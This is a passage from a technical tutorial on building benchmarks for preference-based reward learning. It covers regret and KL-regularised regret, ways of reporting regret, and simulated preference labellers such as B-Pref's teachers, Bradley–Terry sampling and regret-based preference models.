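The second row gives $V(B) = 20$, and the first then gives $V(A) = 9.5/0.55 = 17.27$. The regret is $18 - 17.27 = 0.73$. A policy that always stays earns 1 at every step, for a total value of 10, so its regret is 8. If half of the runs started in B, where no action causes regret, both regrets would halve.

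The same regrets follow from adding up the losses at single decisions. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The performance difference lemma, which Belomestny and colleagues count among the basic tools of the field, implies that

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \big].$$

Each time a policy stays in A, it loses $18 - 17.2 = 0.8$. A policy that always stays loses this at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 10, so it loses 8 in all. The random policy makes $1/0.55 = 1.82$ discounted visits to A and stays in half of them, so it loses 0.73 in all. If a program gets different answers from the two calculations, it has a bug. Unlike a single total, the sum also shows where a policy loses reward.

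### The penalised optimum and its regret

For methods that train with a KL penalty, the designer needs the closed-form optimum given earlier. Its derivation also yields a formula for the regret of any other policy. Take a single prompt and write the objective as

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

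$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}} .$$

The denominator would make this a KL divergence if it were a probability distribution, but its entries don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum $Z$ gives a distribution,

$$\pi^*_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and substituting $Z\,\pi^*_\beta(y)$ for the denominator turns the objective into

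$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta\big).$$

Only the KL term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The unique optimum is therefore $\pi^*_\beta$, its value is $\beta \log Z$, and the regularised regret of any policy is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta\big).$$

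With several prompts, each has its own $Z$, and the regret is the average of this expression over prompts. Han and colleagues base their analysis of DPO on this identity.

The order of the two policies inside the KL matters. The average runs over the learned policy's responses, so never giving a response that the optimum sometimes gives adds little regret, while often giving one that the optimum almost never gives adds a lot. If the arguments were swapped, the regret would be infinite for any policy that never gives some response that the optimum can give. With the correct order, the regret is infinite only if the learned policy chooses a response with reference probability zero. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that this can't happen to a policy that a learner builds from the closed form with bounded reward estimates.

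Computing $e^{r/\beta}$ directly overflows easily. A reward of 10 with $\beta = 0.01$ gives $e^{1000}$, which is too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward before taking exponentials avoids this, and the optimum stays the same because the resulting constant factor cancels against $Z$.

### When the two regrets disagree

For a bandit with three arms, rewards 2, 1 and 0, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the exponentials of the rewards are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They sum to 11.107, so the penalised optimum is about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Its value is $\log(11.107/3) = 1.309$.

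| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty | Plain regret | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best arm | 2.000 | 1.099 | 0 | 0.408 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.309 |
| Penalised optimum | 1.575 | 0.266 | 0.425 | 0 |

The policy that always picks the best arm does better than the uniform policy under plain regret and worse under regularised regret. The uniform policy is the reference policy, so it uses nothing from the labels. The KL identity confirms the figures, with the best-arm policy at a divergence of $-\log 0.665 = 0.408$ from the penalised optimum.

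The reversal depends on $\beta$. Always choosing the best arm earns one more unit of reward than the uniform policy but incurs a penalty of $\beta \log 3$, so it has the lower regularised regret whenever $\beta$ is below 0.91. Ji and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms, noting that an algorithm whose cumulative regularised regret grows only logarithmically may still not achieve the best possible plain regret.

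A low regularised regret limits the plain regret, but sometimes only loosely. Always choosing the best response $y^*$ incurs a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*))$, so the plain regret of any policy is at most its regularised regret plus this penalty. In the bandit the penalty is 1.099. If the reference policy gives the best response a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 for $\beta = 1$, which may exceed the whole range of the rewards.

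A strong penalty also makes it easy to keep regularised regret low. With $\beta = 10$, the uniform policy's regularised regret in the same bandit falls to 0.033, although its plain regret is still 1. Liu (2026) proves in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that the reference policy's regularised regret is at most a constant divided by $\beta$ in any tabular process with bounded rewards. A low regularised regret is therefore impressive only if the reference policy's is much higher, so a benchmark should report both.

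### Penalised decisions over several steps

In a decision process, the penalty applies in every state the agent visits. The optimal values then satisfy a "soft" version of the Bellman equation, in which a weighted average of exponentials replaces the maximum:

$$V^*_\beta(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*_\beta(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Q^*_\beta(s,a)$ is the reward of the action plus the discounted average of $V^*_\beta$ over the next state. Repeated sweeps converge as they do in ordinary value iteration. The optimal policy has the same closed form as before, state by state, with $Q^*_\beta$ in place of the reward. The regret formula also carries over. Liu gives a short proof that

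$$V^*_\beta(s) - V^\pi_\beta(s) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi^*_\beta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big),$$

where $V^\pi_\beta$ is the penalised value of the learned policy, and the states $s_t$ are the ones it visits.

In the two-state process with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that goes half the time, the soft equation gives $V^*_\beta(A) = 17.57$, and the optimal policy goes with probability 0.766. The regularised regret is 0.27 for always going, 0.30 for the reference policy and 14.5 for always staying. Both kinds of regret rank the three policies in the same order here. The penalised optimum is 0.43 lower than the plain one. This difference is much smaller than Liu's bound for a uniform reference policy, $\beta \log |\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)$, which is 6.9 here, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

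Liu explains that if the transitions are deterministic, as they are when a language model adds one token after another, we can treat a whole run as a single response and multiply its reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its total reward. If the transitions are random, this formula changes the odds of lucky outcomes, which no policy can do, and the result favours risk.

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1.2, a gamble gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. The gamble's average reward is 1, so the true penalised optimum chooses it 45% of the time. The shortcut averages $e^2$ and $e^0$ instead of using $e^1$, which produces a policy that chooses the gamble 56% of the time. A benchmark built on the shortcut would score every learner against the wrong policy.

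### Which regret to report

Several measures are computed from the regret of one policy on one instance. They differ in which policies and instances they combine.

| Measure | What the designer computes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple regret | The regret of the final policy | How good is the policy that learning delivers? |
| Cumulative regret | The sum of the regrets over all rounds of learning | How much reward is lost while learning? |
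| Worst-case regret | The largest expected regret over a class of instances | What can the method guarantee? |
| Bayesian regret | The expected regret, averaged over a distribution of instances | How well does the method do on average across such instances? |
| Normalised return | The return, rescaled so that a baseline scores 0 and the optimum 1 | How do results compare across tasks with different reward scales? |

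Simple regret suits a method that trains on a fixed set of labels, because only the final policy will be used. Agnihotri and colleagues also prefer it for training chatbots, since people usually judge the finished system. Cumulative regret matters when each round has real consequences, for instance when users receive the responses that the learner is comparing.

Preference learning has two policies at work in each round, one for each behaviour in the pair. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define cumulative regret as

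$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi_t) + \mathrm{Regret}(\pi'_t) \Big].$$

Some papers may leave out the factor of one half or count only one of the policies, so figures from different papers are not comparable without checking.

The two measures can rank learners differently. In the three-armed bandit, a learner that compares random arms for 100 rounds and then settles on the best one has a cumulative plain regret of 100 and a simple regret of 0. A learner that uses a policy with regret 0.1 in every round has a cumulative plain regret of 10 and a simple regret of 0.1. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyse two variants of one algorithm that differ in this way. Before each round, the algorithm draws a random reward function and trains a policy for it. If the draws centre on the current estimate of the true reward, the cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number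 of rounds. If they centre on zero, the algorithm explores more widely and the cumulative regret may grow in proportion to the number of rounds, but the regret of the final policy still shrinks towards zero.

If cumulative regret is low, a policy picked uniformly at random from all the rounds is good on average, with an expected regret of $R(T)/T$. The last policy can still be bad, because a learner can make a bad update in the final round.

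A benchmark can only approximate worst-case regret, since it tests finitely many instances. The largest regret it finds is a lower bound on the true worst case, and the bound is useful only if the tested instances include hard ones. Liu's simulations use a state with two actions, each leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step until the process leaves it. The learner is given the rewards but has to estimate the probability of leaving each state. Liu tried 13 differences between the two probabilities, generated 900 datasets for each, and reported the difference with the largest average regret. A scan like this is necessary because, as with the reward gaps in the previous section, the hardest case changes with the amount of data. With fewer datasets, the largest average would be partly due to chance, and the designer should then measure the chosen instance again with new data.

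"Worst-case" can also refer to the starting state. Liu's upper bound holds from every starting state, while the simulations average over a distribution of starting states. A policy that performs terribly from a rare starting state will therefore look bad by the worst-case standard but fine on average.

A benchmark that averages regret over randomly drawn instances estimates Bayesian regret, with the designer's random generator as the prior distribution. Agnihotri and colleagues use simple Bayesian regret, which is the regret of the final policy averaged over instances. Their algorithm starts with a normal distribution over the reward weights and updates it as labels arrive. If the designer draws the true weights from that initial distribution, the algorithm has information that competing algorithms may lack. Tests with weights drawn from another distribution would show how much this helps.

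Normalised return uses the formula

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}} - J_{\text{low}}},$$

where $J_{\text{high}}$ is the optimal return and $J_{\text{low}}$ the return of a baseline. One minus this score is the policy's regret divided by the baseline's regret. The choice of baseline can dominate the result. In the two-state process, if the baseline is "always stay", the policy that goes half the time scores 0.91. If that random policy is the baseline, "always stay" scores −10. A random policy is a common choice of baseline, but here it is nearly optimal, so small differences in reward become enormous differences in score. Averages of normalised returns over several tasks can then depend mostly on one task.

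### Where errors enter

When a process is too large for a linear solve, the designer has to run the learned policy and average its returns. Murphy warns that such estimates have very high variance, because each return is a sum of many random rewards. Even in the two-state process, the returns of the policy that goes half the time have a standard deviation of 0.94. With 100 runs, the standard error is 0.09, which is 13% of the regret. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 8,900 runs. As learners improve, their regret shrinks but the noise may not, which can make the best methods the hardest to tell apart.

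If the designer knows the optimal values but can't enumerate the states a policy visits, averaging the losses $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ along the runs is usually better than averaging returns. It removes the effect of chance in the environment from the estimate, and an optimal policy has a regret of exactly zero in every run. The tasks with a built-in optimum use this method.

Simulated runs must also end, even if the theory assumes that they never do. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. In the two-state process, the rewards after step $H$ are worth at most $20 \times 0.9^H$, so 73 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same accuracy takes about 990 steps.

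An unconverged optimum is more dangerous than a noisy one because it shifts every result in the same direction. After 20 sweeps of value iteration from zero, the program's value for A is 15.57. Subtracting the exact value of the random policy, 17.27, gives a regret of −1.70. Fixing this takes little computation, since the greedy policy at that point is already optimal and a linear solve for its value returns exactly 18.

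A similar bias affects penalised problems with too many responses to list. The designer can estimate $Z$ by sampling responses from the reference policy, but the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, and so is the estimated regret. The error is large when a rare response has a high reward. If the reference policy gives the best response 1% of the time, 50 samples miss it in about 60% of attempts.

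Ties between optimal actions don't affect plain regret, because all optimal policies have the same value, but they do affect any score that counts how often the learner picks "the" optimal action. With rewards 2, 2 and 0, a policy that always picks the second arm has zero regret, yet it scores zero on such a count if the program that computes the optimum breaks ties in favour of the first arm. The penalised problem avoids this because its optimum is unique.

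Without discounting, though, ties between actions can be misleading. Murphy describes a corridor in which the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With $\gamma = 1$, moving towards the goal and moving away from it can be equally good, because the agent can always turn round later. A policy that moves back and forth for ever therefore chooses an optimal action at every step, but it never earns the reward, so its regret is 1. With $\gamma < 1$, moving away delays the reward and reduces its discounted value, so the two actions are no longer tied.

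Using a trained agent in place of an unknown optimum introduces additional errors. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues state their theorems in terms of regret, but they don't compute the optimal value for their experiment, in which a simulated cart balances a pole. Instead, they plot each method's estimated true return over ten runs and add a line for the average return of PPO trained on the true reward. The theorems assume a training routine that comes within a chosen distance of the optimum for any reward function. PPO has no such guarantee, so a method's distance from the line reflects both errors in the learned reward and failures of optimisation.

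The distance can also be negative, as in Christiano and colleagues' tests. Replacing negative values with zero would hide the problem and bias the averages upwards. It is better to call the quantity a gap to a named agent and keep its sign. The designer can also use a different comparator, the best policy found by any method, including learning from preferences. If the returns are exact, no tested policy can then have a negative gap, but all the published gaps change whenever somebody finds a better policy.

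How the designer combines runs can introduce another error. Murphy relays a recommendation to summarise results across environments with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores, and to measure its uncertainty by resampling the runs. Dropping the extremes makes the summary more stable, but regret is an expectation and includes rare disasters. If 4 of 20 runs end with a regret of 8 and the others with 0, the mean is 1.6 and the interquartile mean is 0.

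## Generating the preference labels

After fixing the true reward function and choosing the pairs to compare, the designer needs a rule that turns each pair into a preference label. An error-free rule always prefers the behaviour with the higher true reward. A sampled rule computes the probability of each label, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, and draws the label from those probabilities, so it sometimes prefers the worse behaviour. Error-free labels leave out information that some tasks require, even though they look easier to learn from.

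### What error-free labels leave out

An error-free label shows which reward is higher but not by how much. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this matters. A safe action always earns 0. A risky action wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0.5 and it is the better choice. If the prize were 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Error-free labels on single outcomes are the same in both cases, because winning beats the safe outcome and the safe outcome beats losing. A learner that estimates the prize at 9 fits every such label, however many it is given, yet it picks the safe action and has a regret of 0.5.

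Sampled labels can fill this gap because their error rate depends on the size of the reward difference. But with rewards this large, errors are rare. A Bradley–Terry labeller prefers the safe outcome to the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,000 if it is 9. Dividing all the rewards by ten raises these error rates to 25% and 29%, and about 500 comparisons are then enough to separate the two rates by two standard errors.

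In a bandit with fixed rewards, a learner can get the order of the rewards from error-free preference labels. That order is enough for zero plain regret, but zero regularised regret also requires the sizes of the differences between rewards.

Error-free labels are also a problem for algorithms that fit the Bradley–Terry model. If an estimated reward function orders every pair correctly, doubling it makes every label more probable, so the fit keeps improving as the estimate grows. The final scale then depends on when training stops. In DPO, the policy can therefore keep moving away from the reference policy whatever the value of $\beta$.

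In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) minimise the usual Bradley–Terry loss to fit sampled labels. For error-free labels, they solve a linear program to find reward weights that put the preferred behaviour ahead by a small margin in every pair. Many sets of weights may satisfy this condition. The linear program is unsuitable for sampled labels because it has no solution if two labels for the same pair disagree.

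### How the reward scale sets the noise

In the Bradley–Terry model, if two behaviours differ in reward by 0.5, the labeller prefers the better one 62% of the time. Multiplying the reward function by ten raises this to 99.3% without changing the task or its best unregularised policy.

Longer segments have the same effect, because rewards add up over the steps. If the rewards of two 50-step segments differ by 0.01 per step, their totals differ by 0.5, and if they differ by 0.1 per step, their totals differ by 5. A designer who copies the Bradley–Terry formula from one task to another may therefore change the amount of label noise without noticing.

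The solution is to choose the noise level first. The designer multiplies the reward by a factor $c$ and adjusts it until the mean probability of preferring the better behaviour reaches a target. If there are no ties, this mean rises steadily from 0.5 towards 1 as $c$ grows, so a simple search finds the right value. For the three responses with rewards 3, 1 and 0, setting $c = 1$ gives pairwise probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, with a mean of 0.85. Increasing $c$ to 1.31 raises the mean to 0.90.

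Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a target of 0.9 in simulators of pandemic policy, insulin treatment and road traffic. Reward scales differ widely across these tasks. One insulin reward subtracts $10^{13}$ if the patient dies, while the pandemic rewards subtract 0.02 when restrictions change by one level. Their learner compares imagined runs, which the true reward function can't score directly, so they apply the factor to a stand-in fitted to the true ranking of simulated runs.

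The mean probability doesn't fully describe the noise. A mean of 0.9 can come from pairs that all have a probability of 0.9, or from a mixture in which 80% of the pairs have a probability of 1 and 20% have a probability of 0.5, so the designer should also report the spread. The calibration should use pairs like those the learner will encounter, because an algorithm that selects pairs with similar rewards will get noisier labels than one that selects pairs at random.

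Rescaling also affects regularised regret. A learner that fits the standard Bradley–Terry formula will recover $c$ times the original reward, up to a constant. With penalty weight $\beta$, it moves towards the penalised optimum for the rescaled reward, which is the optimum for the original reward with weight $\beta/c$. The designer has to compute both the optimum and the regret with the rescaled reward, because otherwise even a perfect learner would appear to have some regret.

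### The B-Pref teacher, line by line

People don't make mistakes only in the way the Bradley–Terry model predicts. For B-Pref, their 2021 benchmark, Lee and colleagues wrote a simulated teacher that can imitate several other habits. It receives two segments of $H$ steps and works through the following steps:

1. **Skip the pair.** If both total rewards are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the teacher discards the pair, like a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
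2. **Declare a tie.** If the totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, the teacher records that the segments are equally good. The learner treats this label as half a vote for each.
3. **Draw a preference.** Otherwise, the teacher prefers segment 1 with probability
$$\sigma\Big(\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lambda^{H-t}\,\big(r^1_t - r^2_t\big)\Big),$$
where $r^1_t$ and $r^2_t$ are the true rewards of the two segments at step $t$.
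4. **Make a mistake.** With probability $\epsilon$, the teacher reverses the answer.

The rationality constant $\kappa$ controls the noise. At $\kappa = 0$ the teacher chooses either option with equal probability, and as $\kappa$ goes to infinity its error rate falls to zero. The constant $\lambda$ models short memory by giving the last step a weight of 1 and multiplying the weight by $\lambda$ for each step further back. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight.

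Suppose the totals are 6 and 4, the skip threshold is 2, the tie threshold is 1, and $\kappa = \lambda = 1$. The pair passes the first two tests, and the teacher picks the better segment with probability 0.88. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, random mistakes reduce this to 0.80, and the teacher gets at least 10% of its answers wrong even when one segment is far better.

The benchmark has six settings. One uses an error-free teacher, and each of the other five changes one thing about that teacher, so experimenters can see the effect of each change separately.

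| Setting | Change from the error-free teacher |
|---|---|
| Oracle | None |
| Stoc | Samples its answers, with $\kappa = 1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both segments are poor |
| Equal | Declares ties between similar totals |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to recent steps, with $\lambda = 0.9$ |

Rewards differ in scale between tasks, so Lee and colleagues tie the two thresholds to the learner's performance. Each threshold is a tenth of the reward that the current policy earns, on average, over the length of a segment. If a policy earns 500 over 1,000 steps, it averages 25 per 50-step segment, so each threshold is 2.5. The thresholds rise as the learner improves, so two algorithms in the same setting get labels from slightly different teachers. The formula also requires positive returns. If every step has a reward of -1, the tie threshold is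 negative and the teacher never labels a pair as a tie.

When two segments tie exactly, the error-free teacher always prefers the second. This is harmless if the order within each pair is random, but if the second segment always came from the newer policy, the labels for ties would favour newer policies.

### Which errors hurt

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on four tasks. Simulated robots learn to walk in Walker and Quadruped, and a robot arm handles objects in Button Press and Sweep Into. PrefPPO is Christiano and colleagues' method with PPO as its reinforcement-learning algorithm. PEBBLE first explores without any reward, so that the first comparisons show varied behaviour. It then trains with SAC and recalculates the estimated rewards of its old experience whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration phase to make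 the test fair.

For the walking robots, each algorithm's score was its true return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. For the arm, the score was the success rate. These scores compare the algorithms with a trained agent and don't measure regret.

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most tasks, especially the arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong, and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, a hard task, Skip and Equal even gave better results than Oracle. Equal may have done better because its ties show when a difference is small, which Oracle's labels never do.

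The Stoc teacher follows the same formula that both algorithms fit, so a wrong assumption about the labels can't explain the poor results, at least in the walking tasks, where the reward model can represent the true rewards. There must have been too few labels to compensate for the noise. Even with the same $\kappa$, the error rate differs between tasks because it depends on the reward scale and on the segment length, which was 50 steps for the walking robots and 25 for the arm. A calibrated teacher would make the tasks easier to compare.

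Mistake breaks the learner's assumptions more severely, because it is as likely to reverse an obvious answer as a close one. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a wrong label gives a loss of about 0.7 if the reward model scores the segments equally, and about 10 if it scores the better segment 10 higher. A few wrong labels on obvious pairs can therefore distort the fit considerably. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce this effect on Walker by training towards probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but this helped only slightly.

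Newer algorithms have overtaken those in B-Pref, but researchers still use its teachers and tasks. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) reports that RIME (2024) learned well with up to 30% wrong labels and TREND (2025) with up to 40%, although TREND also needed demonstrations. Both tests reversed labels uniformly at random, as B-Pref's Mistake teacher does. Other recent work uses simpler rules. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling Bradley–Terry labels from a hidden reward, either for single actions or for whole runs.

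### Errors that depend on the behaviours

A person is more likely to confuse two similar clips than two very different ones. Li and colleagues represent this with a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the teacher reverses the correct label for a particular pair. For uniform noise, $N$ is a constant. They compare it with several patterns:

- **Similarity noise** reverses labels mostly for similar segments. One version measures similarity directly from the states and actions, and another uses a neural network's summary of them.
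- **Magnitude noise** depends on how much two segments differ in a physical quantity, such as the size of the torques at a robot's joints.
- **Margin noise** reverses the labels of the pairs that the learner's own reward model rates as closest.
- **Hybrid noise** combines margin noise with one of the other patterns.
- **Adversarial noise** picks the errors that RIME is least likely to detect. RIME looks for labels that contradict its reward model's predictions, then corrects or discards them.

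Bradley–Terry labels are also wrong more often for close pairs, but most labels for any given pair are still correct, so a learner can average the errors out. Margin noise reverses every label inside the affected band, so asking again about the same pair gives the same wrong answer as long as the pair stays in the band.

The experiments trained RIME on three simulated robots with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% wrong labels. At each level, they compared eight noise patterns with uniform noise on each robot, for a total of 24 comparisons. With 10% wrong labels, the average return was lower than with uniform noise in 20 of the 24 comparisons (83%). This share was 46% with 20% wrong labels, 75% with 30% and 67% with 40%.

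These counts include some tiny differences. On Quadruped with 10% wrong labels, the average return was 575 with uniform noise and 568 with magnitude noise, with standard deviations of 270 and 168 over five runs. Li and colleagues also tuned one hybrid separately for each robot and noise level, which may exaggerate its effect. Some other differences are too large to be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, with 40% wrong labels, the average return was 309 with uniform noise, 2 with margin noise and practically zero with a hybrid of margin and similarity noise.

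Errors can also be less harmful when they follow a pattern. In Sweep Into with 30% wrong labels, magnitude noise led to more than twice the return of uniform noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can recognise magnitude errors because they all involve large torques or movements.

They also used vision-language models, which interpret images and text, as teachers. On a task where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model got 46% of comparisons wrong. An agent trained on its answers still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread uniformly across comparisons. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a mistake does little damage.

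RIME often lost to at least one of three algorithms that have no defence against wrong labels. It failed to come first in 94% of the HalfCheetah tests, 63% of the Walker tests and 56% of the Quadruped tests. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than this baseline on Walker and Quadruped.

A claim that an algorithm tolerates 30% wrong labels is incomplete without a description of which labels were wrong. A benchmark should test at least two error patterns at the same overall error rate. Margin noise picks the closest pairs using each learner's own reward model, so every algorithm gets different labels and the results aren't directly comparable. The designer can avoid this by picking the closest pairs using the true reward function.

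### Judging rewards or judging decisions

All the rules so far compare the rewards that the segments collect. Knox and colleagues argue that people also judge the decisions made in each segment. Suppose one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just escaped a crash with only a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, but most people would probably prefer the second segment.

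The summed-reward rule prefers segment 1 with probability

$$P_{\text{sum}}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r^1_t - \sum_t r^2_t\Big).$$

The regret-based preference model instead adds up what each segment's actions lose compared with optimal ones:

$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P_{\text{reg}}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\ell(\tau_2) - \ell(\tau_1)\big).$$

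These are the same losses that add up to a policy's regret, but here the sum covers one recorded segment. If nothing in the environment is random and there is no discounting, the loss simplifies to

$$\ell(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

The formula includes the value of the final state, which explains the preference for the car that escaped. In a random environment, the general formula excludes the effect of luck, so a bad decision still counts as bad even if it happens to turn out well.

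The two rules can favor opposite choices. In the two-state process from the previous section, staying in A earns a reward of 1 and going to B earns 0, but going is optimal and staying has a regret of 0.8. In a comparison of one step of each, the summed-reward rule labels staying as preferred with probability 0.73, while the regret-based rule labels going as preferred with probability 0.69.

Adding a constant to every reward also affects the rules differently. If both segments have $H$ steps, adding $c$ to each step's reward increases both totals by $cH$, so their difference and all the summed-reward labels stay the same. But the best policy can change if the agent's actions determine when a run ends. Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of $-1$ for each step until it reaches its destination. The best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 2 to each reward makes it $+1$, and the best policy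 then never reaches the destination.

A learner therefore can't determine from summed-reward labels whether to finish a run quickly or slowly. The designer can avoid this by giving every run the same number of steps, because the constant then adds the same amount to every policy's return. The designer can also let some segments continue past the end of a run, with a fixed reward of zero for the extra steps. The two segments in a pair may then contain different numbers of active steps, in which case the constant no longer cancels out.

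Regret-based labels don't have this problem, because a constant that changes the best actions also changes the losses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels on all pairs of segments are enough to identify the optimal policies, even if the labels are error-free. The labels rank the segments by loss, and the top segments, which have zero loss, contain only optimal actions. Any reward function that produces the same ranking has the same optimal actions.

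### The delivery experiments

Knox and colleagues compared the two rules on 100 random gridworlds, in which a van drives over a grid of cells. In the basic version of the task, the reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Some cells also contain a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1. The experimenters randomized the size, reward values and layout of each gridworld. Each segment consisted of a random starting cell and three random actions.

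The experimenters labelled the same pairs with each rule and fitted a reward function to each set of labels, using a learner that assumed the rule that generated them. They then computed the best policy for each fitted reward and scored it with the true one. The regret-based rule led to near-optimal policies in more of the gridworlds than the summed-reward rule at every dataset size, with both error-free and sampled labels. The difference was statistically significant in 86% of the comparisons.

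This experiment shows that regret-based labels are more informative for a learner whose preference model matches how they were generated. It doesn't show that the regret-based learner is better on the same labels. The teacher has to solve the task to compute $V^*$ and $Q^*$, so its labels contain information about the best actions as well as the rewards. In this respect, a benchmark with such labels is easier.

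To study whether people label in this way, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online, taught them the rewards of one delivery task as amounts of money, and let them drive the van. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing those who hadn't understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Each rule's loss is the average negative log-probability it gave to held-out answers, so lower is better. The regret-based model had a loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward rule 0.62, while guessing gives 0.69. These losses are roughly what the two rules would get by giving each person's actual choice a probability of 0.57 and 0.54, respectively. The regret-based model is better, but neither predicts individual answers well. Part of the loss is unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and no rule can score below 0.69 on those answers.

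With about 180 or more human labels, both rules also led to near-optimal policies, although the regret-based ones usually earned slightly more. With fewer than 100 labels, the regret-based rule succeeded more often. These results come from a single small task whose rewards the participants had just learned, so they are weak evidence about other settings, such as people comparing chatbot answers.

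### Choosing a rule

A designer testing a theorem that assumes Bradley–Terry labels should sample from exactly that formula, calibrate the scale, and leave out skips, ties and mistakes. Error-free labels are useful for finding bugs in tasks where the order of the rewards determines the best policy, because noise can't explain a failure. A designer who wants to predict how algorithms will perform with human labels should use several labelling rules, including one that produces more errors when behaviours are similar and, if the environment is small enough to solve, the regret-based model. The designer should always report the share of labels that contradict the true reward function.

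Using the same rule to generate and to fit the labels is appropriate for testing a theorem, but it can mislead in a comparison of algorithms, because the algorithm that assumes the generating rule has an advantage it may not have with human labels. Bradley–Terry labels favour an algorithm that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over one that solves a linear program, while error-free labels may favour the linear program. Dong and colleagues stress that their learner doesn't assume the rule that generated its labels, but an experiment with one rule can't show how such a learner would do with another. It is better to generate a set of labels with each rule and fit every algorithm to every set.

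Some mismatches are fairly harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that assumes summed rewards but receives regret-based labels. The reward it learns for an action is approximately the negative of the action's loss. With exact values, optimal actions have a reward of 0 and all others have a negative reward, so the best policies stay the same.

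The added constant becomes a problem again when the values are estimated. If the estimates are slightly too high everywhere, the optimal actions have small positive rewards, and an agent that maximises total reward can collect more by driving in circles than by finishing. Knox and colleagues recommend picking the action with the highest learned value in each state, without further planning. Adding a constant to all the values doesn't change that choice.

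## Checking that the benchmark measures reward learning

A policy can have low regret even if it learned nothing from the labels. The training algorithm may have copied good behaviour from its data, or the task may give almost any sensible policy a high return. Before comparing methods, a designer should measure how well policies do when trained with a reward that contains no information.

### Control runs

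The designer first trains a policy directly on the true reward. Its return is roughly what the same algorithm would achieve with a perfect reward model. The designer then trains two more policies on useless rewards, one that is the same constant at every step and one that is always zero. The last control is an untrained policy that acts at random. If the policies trained on useless rewards get nearly the same return as the one trained on the true reward, the benchmark can't be used to tell a good reward model from a bad one.

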